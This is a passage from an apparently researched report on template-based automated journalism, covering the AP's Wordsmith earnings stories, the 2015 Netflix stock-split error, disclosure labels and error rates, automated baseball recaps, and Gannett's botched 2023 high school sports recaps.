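else:
    link = "which "
revenue_sentence = "The " + business + " posted revenue of " + revenue + ", "
                   + link + choice(revenue_verbs[revenue_result]) + " Street forecasts"

when new data arrive: run everything again
```

A few synonyms go a long way. Suppose Wordsmith can choose between:

- two verbs in the headline ("misses" or "falls short of")
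- two forms of the per-share sentence, since some stories begin it with "On a per-share basis" and others end it with "per share"
- two verbs in the expectations sentence ("did not meet" or "fell short of")
- two verbs in the revenue sentence ("missed" or "fell short of")
- three nouns for the year's result ("profit", "earnings" or "net income")

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 versions of the FedEx story, all with the same facts in the same order. One more slot with three options would make 144. Nieman Reports gives a lower estimate of perhaps a dozen variations from the same data. Even so, editors have to check that every phrase works with every other phrase it might appear beside.

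The checks for repetition would rule out some of the combinations. "We don't ever want an article that's 'profit, profit, profit, profit,'" Procopio said. But the FedEx story has "falls short of" in the headline and "fell short of" in the revenue sentence, so the software either did not compare the two phrases or allowed the repetition because they were far enough apart.

Swapping nouns makes a story less dull, but it can also make it less clear. In the 2026 story, FedEx has "earnings" of $1.6 billion in the first paragraph and "net income" of $6.60 a share in the second. The two terms describe the same result, as a total and per share. The next sentence then gives "earnings", this time adjusted, of $6.31 a share. A reader who does not know that net income and earnings can mean the same thing could easily think the story is about three different measures.

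### What the AP left out

Koenig's story about the June 2015 results has most of the same figures as the automated one and gives reasons for them. It opens with a fall in FedEx's share price and reports the company's explanation that fuel surcharges were lower and the dollar was strong. It also reports that FedEx had raised the retirement age for its directors, which could allow Fred Smith, its chairman and chief executive, to stay longer. The Observer-Reporter's *FedEx shares fall on weak quarter, disappointing outlook* is a fuller version that shares much of Koenig's text. It adds an interview with an analyst, who called the quarter "decent", and executives' answers to questions about whether customers such as Amazon might become competitors.

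None of this is in the automated story. Its paragraph on the share price gives only the rises since January and over the past year, although the shares were down 2.7 percent that morning. The story also doesn't compare the results with FedEx's own earlier forecasts, which, according to Nieman Reports, are usually considered a more powerful test of performance than analysts' estimates.

Patterson said that the AP had not found a way to get the context into a structured form quickly enough. Other Wordsmith customers used the software to describe what had driven a result, such as the best-performing shares in an investment portfolio. Automated Insights offered the AP this kind of analysis too, but the AP turned it down at first because it worried that the extra complexity would lead to errors. Nieman Reports called the resulting stories "somewhat lifeless".

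Graefe makes the broader argument that such software can report what is happening but cannot explain why. That is true of fuel surcharges, which FedEx discussed in ordinary paragraphs. It is less true of the loss itself, because the explanation for the loss was in a table. FedEx's *Strong Earnings Growth Expected in Fiscal 2016* (2015), the press release that announced the results, shows how the company got from adjusted earnings to the official loss:

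| Item | Dollars per share |
|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings | 2.66 |
| Change in segment reporting | +0.15 |
| Pension accounting | −4.88 |
| Aircraft write-downs and related charges | −0.62 |
| Legal reserve | −0.47 |
| Official result | −3.16 |

The automated story mentions only "non-recurring costs and asset impairment costs". The deductions fit in a spreadsheet, so a template could have picked the largest and attributed the loss mainly to pension accounting, if Zacks had collected the figures and the AP had written the rule.

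The missing explanation changes the meaning of the headline, which led with a loss caused by an accounting change investors already knew about. Without the pension adjustment, FedEx would have made a profit of $487 million. FedEx (2015) had announced the charge five days earlier and said that it would not affect cash flow. The rule behind the headline was reasonable, since net income is the standard measure of a company's success. Koenig reported the same figure in the fourth paragraph and gave the cause in the same sentence.

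The sentences about the future are more misleading. The automated story gives FedEx's profit for the past year as $3.65 a share and its forecast for the coming year as $10.60 to $11.10. Every number in the story is correct, but anyone reading these two lines together would think FedEx expected to nearly triple its profit. The forecast was for adjusted earnings, before any year-end pension adjustments. The matching figure for the past year was $8.95, and the middle of the forecast range, $10.85, is about 21 percent above that. Koenig avoided the problem by writing "adjusted earnings".

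The AP still had not fixed this eleven years later. Its 2026 story gives the year's profit as $18.55 a share and the forecast as $16.90 to $18.10, without saying whether FedEx calculated them the same way. This time, a careless reader would expect profits to fall.

In other respects the stories have become even simpler. The 2026 FedEx story, as it appeared on WTOP's site, doesn't compare the results with the previous year's or mention the share price. Without the disclosure line it is about 120 words long, slightly shorter than what reporters used to aim to write in their first 15 minutes. Its headline, "FedEx: Fiscal Q4 Earnings Snapshot", doesn't mention that the company beat forecasts by 6.8 percent, whereas in 2015 a miss of 1.5 percent was included in the headline. A neutral headline can never be wrong about whether a company beat its forecasts, but it doesn't help an editor decide which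 of several hundred snapshots to open.

Uniformity also has advantages. Anyone can compare the FedEx stories from 2023 and 2026 line by line, and a customer extracting the revenue figure from every story will find it in the same place. The AP also had good reason to be cautious about adding rules, since each one has to work for thousands of companies its author has never looked at. Even in the simple version, a stock split at Netflix in July 2015 caused a serious error.

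### Reporters and the formula

Procopio compared Wordsmith's way of building on earlier sentences to "how a human might write", and Nieman Reports called the software a trainee. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) compares the simplest systems of this kind to "Mad Libs", a party game in which players fill the gaps in a prewritten text. Wordsmith did more than fill gaps, but the pseudocode shows that even the human-sounding "also" needs only one comparison between two results.

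Reporters were already writing to a formula. CBS News' *FedEx profit rises on growth in ground shipping* covers the same quarter one year earlier, in June 2014, just before the AP began automating. It gives the earnings per share and how far they beat the forecast, then adds, "Revenue also topped expectations." It calls FedEx "the package-delivery company" to avoid repeating the name. The Washington Examiner's *FedEx 4Q profit rises on growth in ground shipping* is a longer version with some of the same sentences, so both presumably came from a news agency. The Examiner version also calls FedEx "the Memphis-based company." These stories already used almost every device that Nieman Reports explained in its notes on the automated story.

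Fox Business used a similar formula in a brief item on the 2015 results, *FedEx's Stock Falls After Profit, Sales Miss Expectations*, which gives the loss, the year-earlier profit, the adjusted earnings and the revenue in much the same order. It does give some idea of how far earnings missed, though, by describing the adjusted figure as "just shy of" the FactSet estimate.

Patterson and her colleagues had spelled out the reporters' own formula in enough detail for programmers to use. They automated the part of the job that Kevin Roose remembered as copying numbers into an outline. The resemblance between the automated stories and the handwritten ones is therefore weak evidence that software had learned to write like a person.

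The 2014 story also shows the rest of the job. FedEx's profit had risen 141 percent, from $303 million to $730 million. As in 2015, unusual accounting charges had distorted the comparison, this time by lowering the earlier year's profit and so exaggerating the growth. After the $303 million, the story adds "when write-downs weighed on the results."

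## Checking, labelling and correcting automated stories

A reporter who notices that the figures need explaining can add a clause about write-downs. When software writes the story, someone has to anticipate that need while writing the rules or notice it while reading the result. AP editors soon stopped reading most of the stories before publication, so they relied heavily on the rules.

### From full review to spot checks

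In *The AP Considers Ethics of Robot Journalism with Automated Insights* (Doll, 2015), Tom Kent, the AP's standards editor, said the agency had spent close to a year running stories through the software and adjusting it. The five reporters on the project checked everything they would have checked in any other story, from spelling to arithmetic. They found "a fair number of errors", Patterson said in White's post, and the AP then worked with Zacks and Automated Insights to prevent them from recurring.

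The first stories reached customers around mid-July 2014. Ferrara told Beaujon in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived* that people had checked all of them. The AP published some exactly as the software had written them, while others had "bugs here and there". "The tap isn't fully open yet," Ferrara said. For the rest of that first quarter, editors kept checking the data and wording of every draft.

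From October, most stories went straight to the wire and editors only spot-checked them, as the AP had planned from the start. The exceptions were stories about the 300 or so companies that the business desk still followed closely.

Reviewing every story for one quarter is a short test, because it covers only what happens in that quarter. Most American companies end their financial year in December and report on it in January or February, so the paragraph that begins "For the year" would first have gone out in bulk after editors had stopped reading most stories. The AP may have tested it on older results. Rare events are harder to test for because someone has to anticipate them.

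### Editing a template

Editors of automated stories mark up a draft and developers change the code, so the correction applies to every later story. Nieman Reports describes this as the real challenge of editing such stories. When an editor corrects a reporter's story, only that story improves, and the reporter may repeat the mistake.

Flaws in automated stories also repeat. The carelessly written rule from the previous section reports a smaller loss than expected as a bad miss. If 200 companies lost less than analysts expected in one quarter, the software would make that mistake in 200 stories, while a reporter who made it would spoil one. The double place names on WTOP's site in August 2026 are a harmless example of a repeated flaw.

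Changing the template does not fix stories that are already on the wire. Someone has to find each of them and issue a correction. In this example, the editor knows to check the stories about every company that analysts expected to lose money.

Wordsmith took each company's location and line of business from a database, so if a company moved its headquarters, its stories would give the wrong city every quarter until somebody updated the entry. Graefe searched online for corrected AP stories and found that the vast majority of the errors were in minor details, such as where a company was based or when its quarter ended.

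### The disclosure line

In June 2014 the AP promised to label the stories, and the first ones had a disclosure line at the end. It began with "This story was generated automatically by Automated Insights", followed by a web address and a credit to Zacks for the data. The AP did not always include the word "automatically". It is in a General Electric story quoted by Poynter (2015) and in the FedEx story of June 2015, but the Apple story of January 2015 has only "generated by Automated Insights".

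If a reporter rewrote an automated story, the AP kept the line but changed its beginning to "Elements of this story were generated partly by Automated Insights". *For News Organizations*, a chapter of Graefe's Tow Center guide, gives this wording without "partly".

Readers could learn from the line whose software had produced the story and where the figures came from. The web address led to an explanation of how the automation worked, and the AP encouraged its customers to share the link with their readers. But readers unfamiliar with Automated Insights might take it for a firm of analysts, especially when the line omitted the word "automatically". The Tow Center chapter expresses doubt that readers understood such lines.

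The line was the same whether or not an editor had read the story, so readers could not tell the checked stories of July 2014 from the unchecked ones that followed. When a reporter reworked a story, the line did not show which parts the reporter had written. It also credited the whole story to Automated Insights, although AP editors had decided what the story should contain, so a reader who objected to the FedEx headline would have complained to the wrong company. The line did not mention that the AP had invested in Automated Insights.

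Kent thought people worried too much about this kind of transparency. "Human journalism isn't all that transparent," he told Nieman Reports. Newspapers don't tell readers that the reporter had a head cold, or that the company in the story had just hung up on him. Kent argued that automated stories may even be more transparent, because people can examine the rules behind them. That is true for people who have the rules, as the AP and Automated Insights did, but readers had just a link to an explanation. Experts at a workshop described in the Tow Center chapter agreed that most organisations were unlikely to disclose their algorithms fully unless they had something to gain.

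Kent also expected that once automated writing became normal, some publishers might stop disclosing which parts of a story software had written. The AP was still labelling its earnings stories in August 2026.

### The Netflix error of July 2015

The AP's best-known automated mistake came from a share split. Netflix (2015) announced on 23 June that it would give shareholders six new shares for each one they held, and that trading at the new price would begin on 15 July. A split changes the number of shares but not their total value. Someone with one share worth $700 ends up with seven worth $100 each. According to Fox Business' *Netflix's Stock Now a Lot Cheaper After 7-for-1 Split Takes Effect* (2015), Netflix closed at $702.60 on 14 July. Divided by seven, that is $100.37.

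Netflix published its second-quarter results after the market closed on 15 July, the first day of trading at the new price. It had made $26.3 million, or 6 cents a share. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, the AP headlined its story "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts" and compared the 6 cents with a forecast of 32 cents. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes a second mistake from the same story: "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year".

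The 71 percent figure matches the fall between two closing prices, one unadjusted for the share split and one from after it. Macrotrends' *Netflix* gives a split-adjusted price of $48.8014 for the end of 2014, and the unadjusted price was seven times that, or $341.61. An AP report on the evening of 15 July 2015 had the shares up $9.71 to $107.84 in late trading, so they had closed that day at $98.13, which is 71 percent below $341.61.

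> What the AP reported: 98.13 ÷ 341.61 = 0.287, a fall of 71 percent
>
> The true change: 98.13 ÷ 48.80 = 2.01, a rise of 101 percent

The wrong forecast came from the same mistake. Both times, the software compared a figure from before the split with one from after it.

| | Mixed, as in the AP's story | All before the split | All after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, end of 2014 | $341.61 | $341.61 | $48.80 |
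| Share price, 15 July 2015 | $98.13 | $686.91 | $98.13 |
| Change | −71% | +101% | +101% |
| Forecast earnings per share | 32 cents | 32 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Actual earnings per share | 6 cents | 42 cents | 6 cents |
| Result | miss | beat | beat |

Either set of figures would have given the right answer if the software had used it throughout. Each number was correct within its own set, so checking the numbers one at a time against their sources would have found no errors.

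Other outlets put the forecast at 4 cents after the split. *Netflix streams its way to another blockbuster quarter, share price soars* (Roberts, 2015) gives the equivalent figure before the split, 28 cents. Netflix beat both estimates, and its shares rose almost 10 percent that evening. Meanwhile, the AP was telling readers that the company had disappointed investors and lost most of its value since January.

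Wordsmith had no automatic warning for implausible values, according to Nieman Reports. A simple check would have held back any story in which a share price had fallen by more than half since January, though editors would also have had to review a few genuine collapses each quarter. A better check would have compared the price with the previous day's, since Netflix's $98.13 was 86 percent below the $702.60 of the day before. Such checks are easy to design in hindsight, but share splits are a normal part of business news, and Netflix had given three weeks' notice of this one.

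An AP reporter, Liedtke, also covered the results, writing in *Correction* that the shares had more than doubled that year and that earnings were two cents above the average estimate collected by FactSet. The AP's human and automated stories therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same results. Liedtke's story also needed correcting, because it said the split had taken place the week before.

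Roberts handled the split correctly but gave Netflix's revenue as $1.481 billion, while the AP and Splinter had $1.64 billion. That was either a mistake or a narrower measure of revenue. People make errors in earnings stories, as the AP often pointed out, but Liedtke only got a date wrong, while the automated story reported the opposite of what had happened.

Ferrara told Splinter the same day that the AP did not yet know the cause. If the software had used the wrong numbers, he said, that would be "no different than when a human makes an error". A hurried reporter could indeed have made the forecast error by copying the old estimate. The comparison is weaker for the share price, because anyone who followed Netflix closely enough to write about it would have known that the shares had not fallen 71 percent.

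The AP corrected the story by the same process it used for handwritten ones. The *Los Angeles Times* and CNBC soon had the right estimates on their sites, but uncorrected copies stayed online elsewhere because a correction on the wire does not automatically fix every copy. Splinter could tell from the disclosure line at the bottom of CNBC's version that software had been involved.

### Were there fewer errors?

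Both partners said in January 2015 that the automated stories had "far fewer errors" than the handwritten ones. Nieman Reports asked Patterson, who oversaw all of the business desk's corrections, for the figures. She said the error rate was lower than before but declined to give exact numbers. Ferrara told Graefe that the rate had fallen from about 7 percent to about 1 percent, mostly because there were fewer typing errors and transposed digits.

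It is plausible that automation reduced errors. Kent called the old manual process a "prescription for mistakes", and software makes the same calculation correctly every time, without fatigue. But the AP did not publish the data behind Ferrara's percentages or explain what it counted as an error.

Although the error rate fell, the AP was probably publishing more earnings stories with errors than before, because it was publishing so many more stories. At 7 percent, 300 handwritten stories a quarter would include about 21 with errors, while at 1 percent, 3,700 automated stories would include 37. Those errors were spread over far more companies, and readers who previously had no story may still be better off.

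The 1 percent figure may also be too low. Once editors stopped reading most of the stories, the AP could count only the errors that someone noticed. Fewer people read about a company with a profit of $66,000 than about Apple, though the company has a reason to complain if its profit is misreported.

Graefe's online search found thousands of corrected stories by the start of 2016. The AP had published perhaps 17,000 automated stories by then, and Ferrara's figure of 1 percent would be only 170 of them. But the search probably counted the same corrections many times, since a single AP story can appear on dozens of sites. It is therefore weak evidence against Ferrara's figure, which also had little evidence behind it.

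### Bad data or bad rules

The AP blamed nearly all of the remaining errors on the data. Patterson said that by September 2015 it had traced only two published errors to the algorithm. The AP had published more than 10,000 automated stories by then. At Ferrara's rate, those stories would have contained at least 100 errors, and the algorithm would have caused about 2 percent of them.

Zacks' analysts still entered figures by hand, and Nieman Reports lists typos and transposed numbers among the errors that remained in automated stories. Kevin Roose had predicted that these stories would be more accurate because the figures would come from data feeds, with no human copying and pasting.

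Distinguishing bad data from bad rules helps in deciding what to repair, because rewriting the template will not help if Zacks typed a figure wrongly. It is less useful for deciding who was responsible. Patterson thought it was wrong to blame automation for mistakes like the one about Netflix. "If the data's bad you get a bad story," she said. A firm that worked with the AP on its 2017 report similarly wrote on MediaShift (2017) that inaccurate stories would often come from bad information, not necessarily from bad reporting.

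However, the AP had chosen Zacks as its data supplier, specified the figures it wanted, and decided that most stories could go out without anyone reading them. If a reporter copies a wrong number from a press release, the newspaper still corrects the story under its own name, because checking the number was part of its job. The AP also corrected its Netflix story under its own name, regardless of what it said had caused the error.

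The AP counted the Netflix error as a data error, since the figures should have reflected the stock split. Graefe wrote that the algorithm "failed to realize" that a split had taken place, and concluded that developers need to plan for unusual events. Both descriptions are accurate, because Zacks could have adjusted the figures and the AP could have asked for a rule to flag any unadjusted figures.

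Some problems would not appear in the count. The FedEx story's lines about past and future profit were misleading, but every figure was right and the software followed its rules, so the AP had nothing to correct.

### Kent's checklist

In March 2015, four months before the Netflix error, Kent set out his own standards in *An Ethical Checklist for Robot Journalism* (Kent, 2015). It lists ten questions for editors to ask and is based partly on a talk he gave the year before. Several of the questions assume that the publisher is responsible for its automated stories. Kent says editors should be able to explain how a story's facts were chosen and ordered, and he considers "The computer did it" a poor explanation.

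Kent thought that figures published by companies, stock exchanges and governments were probably safe to use in automated stories, with regular checks that they were arriving properly, but that football scores sent in by the players' fathers would need more care. Editors should also make sure they have the right to use the data. Kent told Doll that accurate information from the internet may still be under copyright.

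He asked publishers at least to tell readers that a story was automated, and preferably to link to an explanation of the data and the process. The AP did both. He wanted automated stories to match the publisher's usual style, since readers may be suspicious of text that feels different. He also wanted the software to vary its approach when the facts called for it.

Kent recommended the AP's own sequence of thorough testing, a human check of every story, and then automatic publication with spot checks. He warned that errors can "quickly metastasize" into thousands of bad stories. But his checklist does not include an automatic alarm for figures that look absurd. Its advice on data would not have prevented the Netflix error either, because the share prices came from a stock exchange, a source Kent considered probably safe.

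Kent did not think automation made news objective. He told Doll that an earnings story can lead with net income, total sales or earnings per share, and that people can criticise that choice like any other decision in journalism. Kent advised editors to document their algorithms carefully so that they always understood why the software produced what it did. He also advised them to review the rules from time to time, as a reporter should review how she covers her subject.

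The last items on the checklist cover uses of automation other than earnings stories. Kent asked whether software that adds pictures might pick up satirical or hateful ones, and whether software that summarises articles finds the main points. A summary program the AP had tried on the Book of Genesis left out the Garden of Eden. He also expected automation to reach political news, where a politician might demand to know why he was not in the first paragraph more often and activists might ask for the source code.

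### The AP's 2017 report

The AP published a longer guide, *The Future of Augmented Journalism*, in April 2017 (Lichterman, *Want to bring automation to your newsroom?*, 2017). Francesco Marconi, who worked on strategy at the AP, wrote it with Alex Siegman, a research fellow, and some help from AI systems. It draws on the AP's own experience and interviews with dozens of experts (Manafy, 2017). They used "augmented journalism" to mean journalists using AI to improve their reporting, writing and editing. They predicted that by 2027 newsrooms would routinely use AI to find patterns in data, turn speech into text and analyse images, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

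The guide confirms that the AP was still sending out earnings stories "without human intervention" almost two years after the Netflix error, while journalists watched for mistakes and corrected them. According to the guide, the templates and data feeds also need continual maintenance because basic company information changes from quarter to quarter. Nieman Lab's summary does not mention an automatic check for implausible figures.

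Marconi and Siegman warned newsrooms about unchecked algorithms, disruption to the way people work, and a widening gap between the skills reporters have and the ones they need. They illustrated the danger of unchecked algorithms with an invented case in which journalists want to find forests that oil companies have cleared for drilling. The journalists train a system on satellite images with and without this kind of clearance, and it picks out four places. When they visit, they find that none was cleared for drilling. One had burned, and a timber company had cut down the trees at another.

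Every picture the team had used to train the system had mountains in it, so the system learned to look for mountains and ignored the drilling. After the Netflix error, the AP could identify the missing adjustment and decide where to put it. The journalists in the invented case couldn't find and delete a rule about mountains, because nobody had written one.

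## Automated sports reports from 2015

The AP took the same rule-based approach to sport, which needed many more rules because games vary far more than company results. In March 2015 it announced plans for thousands of automated stories about American college sport, beginning that spring with baseball in Division I, the top tier, according to Mullin (2015). The plan also included the lower divisions, which few news organisations covered. "Every college sports town will have some level of coverage," said Barry Bedlan, the AP's deputy director of sports products.

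Ferrara told Poynter (2015) that many customers wanted this coverage, but that sending reporters to all those games would have been too expensive. Ferrara also called the traditional game story "an endangered species", since fans could already follow games on Twitter and television. That view seems at odds with producing thousands more game stories. It makes sense for the big leagues, where fans have already seen the game, but a short recap of a Division III baseball game may be the only account of it.

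The AP next extended automated recaps to minor league baseball, where major league clubs develop their players. On 30 June 2016 it announced coverage of 142 teams in 13 leagues, using data from MLB Advanced Media, the leagues' official statistician. According to Mullin (2016), the AP had covered some minor league games until 2006, and the new total would be more than 10,000 games a year. Automated Insights said nearly 10,000, which is more likely. A full minor league season is about 140 games, and each game involves two teams, so 142 teams could play about 9,940 games at most.

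Automated Insights also pointed out that the recaps displaced nobody, since the AP had no minor league coverage to replace. But in the Spokesman-Recorder's *From a sportswriter’s notebook* (2016), Charles Hallman argued that automation would eventually reach the major leagues, and that Black journalists, already scarce in sports media, would be among the first to lose out. Ferrara had told Poynter that major league baseball and professional football were "our next wave", though he promised that AP reporters would still attend those games.

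Fifteen months passed between the college announcement and the minor league launch. AP baseball editors and reporters used some of that time to configure Wordsmith to match their news judgment, according to WRAL TechWire. Testing on live baseball games is also slow, because most minor league teams play only from April to September and an unusual ending may not come up for weeks. Testers can run old games through the software, but they still have to think to look for ones with unusual endings.

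Vista Equity Partners, which owned the sports data company STATS, bought the AP's supplier, Automated Insights, in February 2015. WRAL TechWire described the AP as a former investor in Automated Insights.

### Instructions for sports editors

The Associated Press' *BC-BBM-Minor League Baseball Recaps,ADVISORY* explained how newspapers could get the recaps, which were available only to AP Sports subscribers. Each recap had a slug, the short label that identifies a story on the wire, such as "BC-BBM-Sounds-Storm Chasers" for a game between Nashville and Omaha. Editors could search for the recaps under product code 45437, and papers that didn't already take the full sports feed had to select "Automated Insights - Minor League Baseball" in their delivery settings.

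The code let editors tell the automated recaps from stories by AP reporters without opening them. Readers had to rely on a line at the bottom of each recap, much like the disclosure line on earnings stories.

Fox Sports published the advisory itself on its website, complete with Bedlan's phone number. Its system had presumably posted whatever arrived on the feed.

### Finding the turning point

The AP decided in advance which of the about twenty figures used for an earnings story belonged at the top, but any of the perhaps 80 turns at bat in a baseball game could be the most important. To write a game story, the software has to calculate the score and the runners' positions after each play, select which plays to mention, and put them in a readable order.

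The recap of a late June 2016 game between the State College Spikes and the Brooklyn Cyclones shows how this worked. TechStory's *Associated Press Using AI to Write Minor League Baseball Articles* (2016) reprints it in full. It is about 250 words long, slightly over the average of 150 to 225 that the AP had told editors to expect. State College won 9-8 in the 11th inning, two innings past the usual nine. With runners on all three bases, a pitch hit the batter, Dylan Tice. This sent Tice to first base and moved every runner forward one base, so the runner on third scored the winning run.

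The recap begins with that pitch. Section one described software that looks for the play that most changed a team's chance of winning, but that method would have chosen something else. When the pitch hit Tice, State College was already the favourite. Teams with the bases loaded and one out score at least once about 66 percent of the time, and if State College had failed, the game would have carried on roughly even:

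> 0.66 + (0.34 × 0.5) = 0.83

So the pitch raised State College's chance from about 83 percent to 100. The other figures in this table are rougher estimates that assume there was one out.

| Play | Score afterwards | State College's chance of winning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Brosher's grand slam, a home run worth four runs, 7th inning | Brooklyn 8-7 | 75% to 35% | −40 |
| Ryan McCarvel's single, 7th inning | 8-8 | 45% to 60% | +15 |
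| Pitch hits Tice, 11th inning | State College 9-8 | 83% to 100% | +17 |

Brosher's grand slam was easily the biggest of the three, but it came for the losing team. A simpler rule that picks the last play to put the winner ahead would produce the published opening.

```
lead_play = none
for each play, in order:
    if the winner was tied or behind before it, and ahead after it:
        lead_play = play
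```

This rule is a reconstruction, not Wordsmith's code. Under it, the program would store the play that put State College ahead in the first inning, then replace it with the pitch in the 11th. The rule also fits the sample that Poynter printed in 2015, in which North Carolina beat Virginia Tech 9-8. That story opens with a wild pitch that let in the go-ahead run in the 10th inning.

The rule would work poorly for a 12-1 win, because the winner might have taken the lead on an unremarkable play in the first inning and scored eleven more runs afterwards. A good recap might begin with the pitcher, or with a player who hit three home runs. The software therefore has to classify the game before choosing an opening. Robbie Allen of Automated Insights told Poynter that it could pick out a double in the eighth inning or, in basketball, a missed free throw near the end.

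After the opening, the recap goes back to the first inning and continues in order. Brooklyn led 1-0, State College led 5-1, Brooklyn led 8-7, and State College tied it at 8-8. Each score marks a change of lead or a tie. The recap skips the five runs that took the score from 5-1 to 7-4, because State College stayed ahead. Most reporters with 250 words would have made the same cut. The pitchers and the players' totals come last.

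### What the record of plays left out

According to the recap's second paragraph, Danny Hudzina, who scored the winning run, "reached base on a sacrifice hit, advanced to second on a sacrifice bunt" and moved to third on an out. A sacrifice bunt is a soft tap of the ball that usually gets the batter out but lets a teammate on base move forward. "Sacrifice hit" is its official name, so the software used two terms for one kind of play.

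The recap also left out a good story. Only one man was out when Tice came to bat, so Brooklyn must have failed to get anyone out on either bunt. Hudzina's bunt could count as a sacrifice only if a teammate was already on base, and that teammate would have scored the winning run first unless Brooklyn had put him out, probably at home plate. If the recap is accurate, State College won after Brooklyn botched two chances and made a desperate play to save the game. A reporter could hardly have left that out. The software had data on each play but evidently no rule for detecting how the plays were connected.

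Some of the recap's other claims are true but mean little. It reports a "season-high nine walks" for State College and a season-high 14 hits for Brooklyn, but their league's short season, which starts in mid-June, was less than two weeks old. The phrase "erratic Brooklyn pitching" is an interpretation of the nine walks, which could also have resulted from patient batters or a strict umpire.

Better rules could not have supplied facts missing from the game record. The record shows that a pitch hit Tice but not whether he was hurt. A substitution can hint at an injury during a game, but this game was over. Allen's example of a missing fact was an outfielder losing the ball in the sun. Baseball records often include the weather at the start of a game, but the official scorer would normally just credit the batter with a hit. The data also doesn't include anything a manager said afterwards, or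 why Brooklyn's fielders couldn't get an out on two bunts in a row.

Ferrara answered this objection by saying, "We go and report it." The AP could do that for the major leagues, where it had reporters at every game. It automated these minor league stories because it had no reporters at the games, so someone at a local paper would have to notice that a story was missing and call the AP.

The disclosure line under the State College recap credits Automated Insights, with data "from and in cooperation with" MLB Advanced Media and Minor League Baseball. The recaps also appeared on the websites of Minor League Baseball and its teams. The league was therefore both supplying the facts and publishing the coverage, which would look odd in business news. This probably did little harm to the reporting of runs and hits, but it made the recaps unlikely to include anything the league preferred to keep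 quiet.

### Previews, and what runs in 2026

From 2019 the AP mostly expanded into previews, which appear before a game and so don't have to identify its turning point. The previews were also for sports that AP reporters already covered. The agency had reporters at all 1,230 regular-season games in the NBA, the main professional basketball league, but had never previewed every one. Automated previews began on 23 January, according to SNPA's *AP to preview every NBA game with automation from HERO Sports*. AP editors helped write the templates, and the data company Sportradar supplied current and historical statistics.

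The AP quickly added more leagues. In February it began previewing over 5,000 men's college basketball games a season with Wordsmith and STATS data. *Associated Press to Automate NCAA Men’s Basketball Game Previews* (Booton, 2019) says the system was meant to run "eventually without human input". Ice hockey previews went out "without the intervention of editors", according to SNPA's *AP to add automated stories previewing NHL games*. The same announcement lists the AP's other automated stories but does not include college baseball recaps. The AP had probably dropped college baseball, the sport it started with, or never produced many of those recaps.

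In July 2019 the AP chose Data Skrive, a sister company of HERO Sports, as its preferred supplier for 14 sports and leagues. Data Skrive (2019) emphasised gambling, which several American states had just legalised, and newspapers without betting writers. The contract was for four years, which would have taken it to mid-2023 (Data Skrive, *The four-year deal provides automated content for game previews, recaps, and predictions*). Major League Soccer previews began that October.

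The AP's automated sports coverage in 2026 is much harder to establish. The minor league service cannot have survived in its original form, because Major League Baseball cut its affiliated teams to 120 in 2021 and the league that included State College and Brooklyn closed. In a statement quoted in Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash*, apparently from 2024, an AP spokesperson said the agency still used AI and automation for "some sports preview and recap stories", all with a disclaimer. Associated Press' *AP updates newsroom standards for artificial intelligence*, from July 2026, lists neither automated sports stories nor earnings stories among the approved uses of AI, but the earnings stories were still running in August. Some automated sports stories probably continue too, but no public count shows how many or for which leagues.

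It is also unclear what technology produces the AP's recaps. Front Office Sports described them as generative AI, meaning the work of a language model, but the AP's statement did not use that term, and its original recaps came from templates. Data Skrive's *Content on Demand*, a press release about its work for college teams, says the company had already used generative AI in that work for three years. Sportradar, which used to supply news organisations with only the figures, began selling its own AI-generated previews and recaps in June 2026, with the recaps due within 30 minutes of the final whistle, according to its *GenAI Automated Content API* (2026).

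### Gannett's high school recaps

Templates can also fail badly. For several days in August 2023, the newspaper chain Gannett's papers published dozens of high school sports recaps by LedeAI, a small Ohio company. One in the *Columbus Dispatch* called a football game a "close encounter of the athletic kind", which readers shared and mocked. A soccer report began with the winning school's name followed by WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT, a placeholder the software had failed to fill, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023).

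LedeAI's co-founder Jay Allred explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that humans had written every phrase in these stories, which many people took for the work of something like ChatGPT. The software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and put the score into a matching template. Allred blamed the unfilled mascot placeholders, and some stories with two nearly identical opening paragraphs, on bugs in code that LedeAI had written specially for Gannett.

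The strange phrases had a different cause, which was a lack of detail in the data. LedeAI's scores came from ScoreStream, a service where fans often report the results. The State College recap could name the players because the official data had every play. LedeAI had little more than the score after each quarter, so its writers had almost nothing to vary except the language. Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) quotes descriptions of a scoreboard that "was in hibernation in the fourth quarter" and a team that "shifted into victory gear". The AP had avoided such phrases in its earnings stories by giving Wordsmith a small, plain vocabulary.

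Gannett paused the recaps in every market that used them. Duffy reports in *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* that the company also updated several *Dispatch* stories and added a note about "errors in coding, programming or style". Readers could not tell from the note whether the original had contained a factual error or only clumsy wording. Allred accepted the criticism as valid and removed the phrases.

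Gannett most obviously lacked an initial period of full review, like the AP's for earnings stories. Anyone who read the soccer report would have seen the missing mascots in its first sentence. The *Dispatch*'s ethics page required staff to verify AI-generated content, but Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether its newsrooms had reviewed the recaps. LedeAI had people check the phrases in its database, twice by Allred's account, but this was no substitute for reading the finished story.

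In a 2015 checklist, Kent had warned about relying on football scores from players' fathers, and ScoreStream gets its scores in much the same way. Better data would have given LedeAI more to write about, but it would not have fixed the bugs. Even a simple check that held back any story containing an underscore could have stopped the worst of them.

Gannett could also less credibly present the recaps as extra coverage than the AP could, because it had recently closed ThisWeek Community News, a group of suburban Columbus papers known for their local sports reporting. This was the first high school football season without them.

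By August 2023, Allred's own news site, Richland Source, had been using the phrase "close encounter" for years in articles with the byline Otto Newsdesk and a link explaining that the author was an AI tool. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Allred for On the Media, searched the site and found more than 140 articles from 2023 alone with that phrase or a similar one.

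## Whether readers could tell, and how labels affected their trust

Readers easily recognised Gannett's high school recaps as machine-written because of their unfilled placeholders and strange phrases. Template stories that work properly are harder to identify. Very few experiments have tested whether readers can tell them from a reporter's work, although the research is usually summarised as showing that they can't. Many more have had people rate the stories, often after telling them who the author was.

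### The Swedish football experiment

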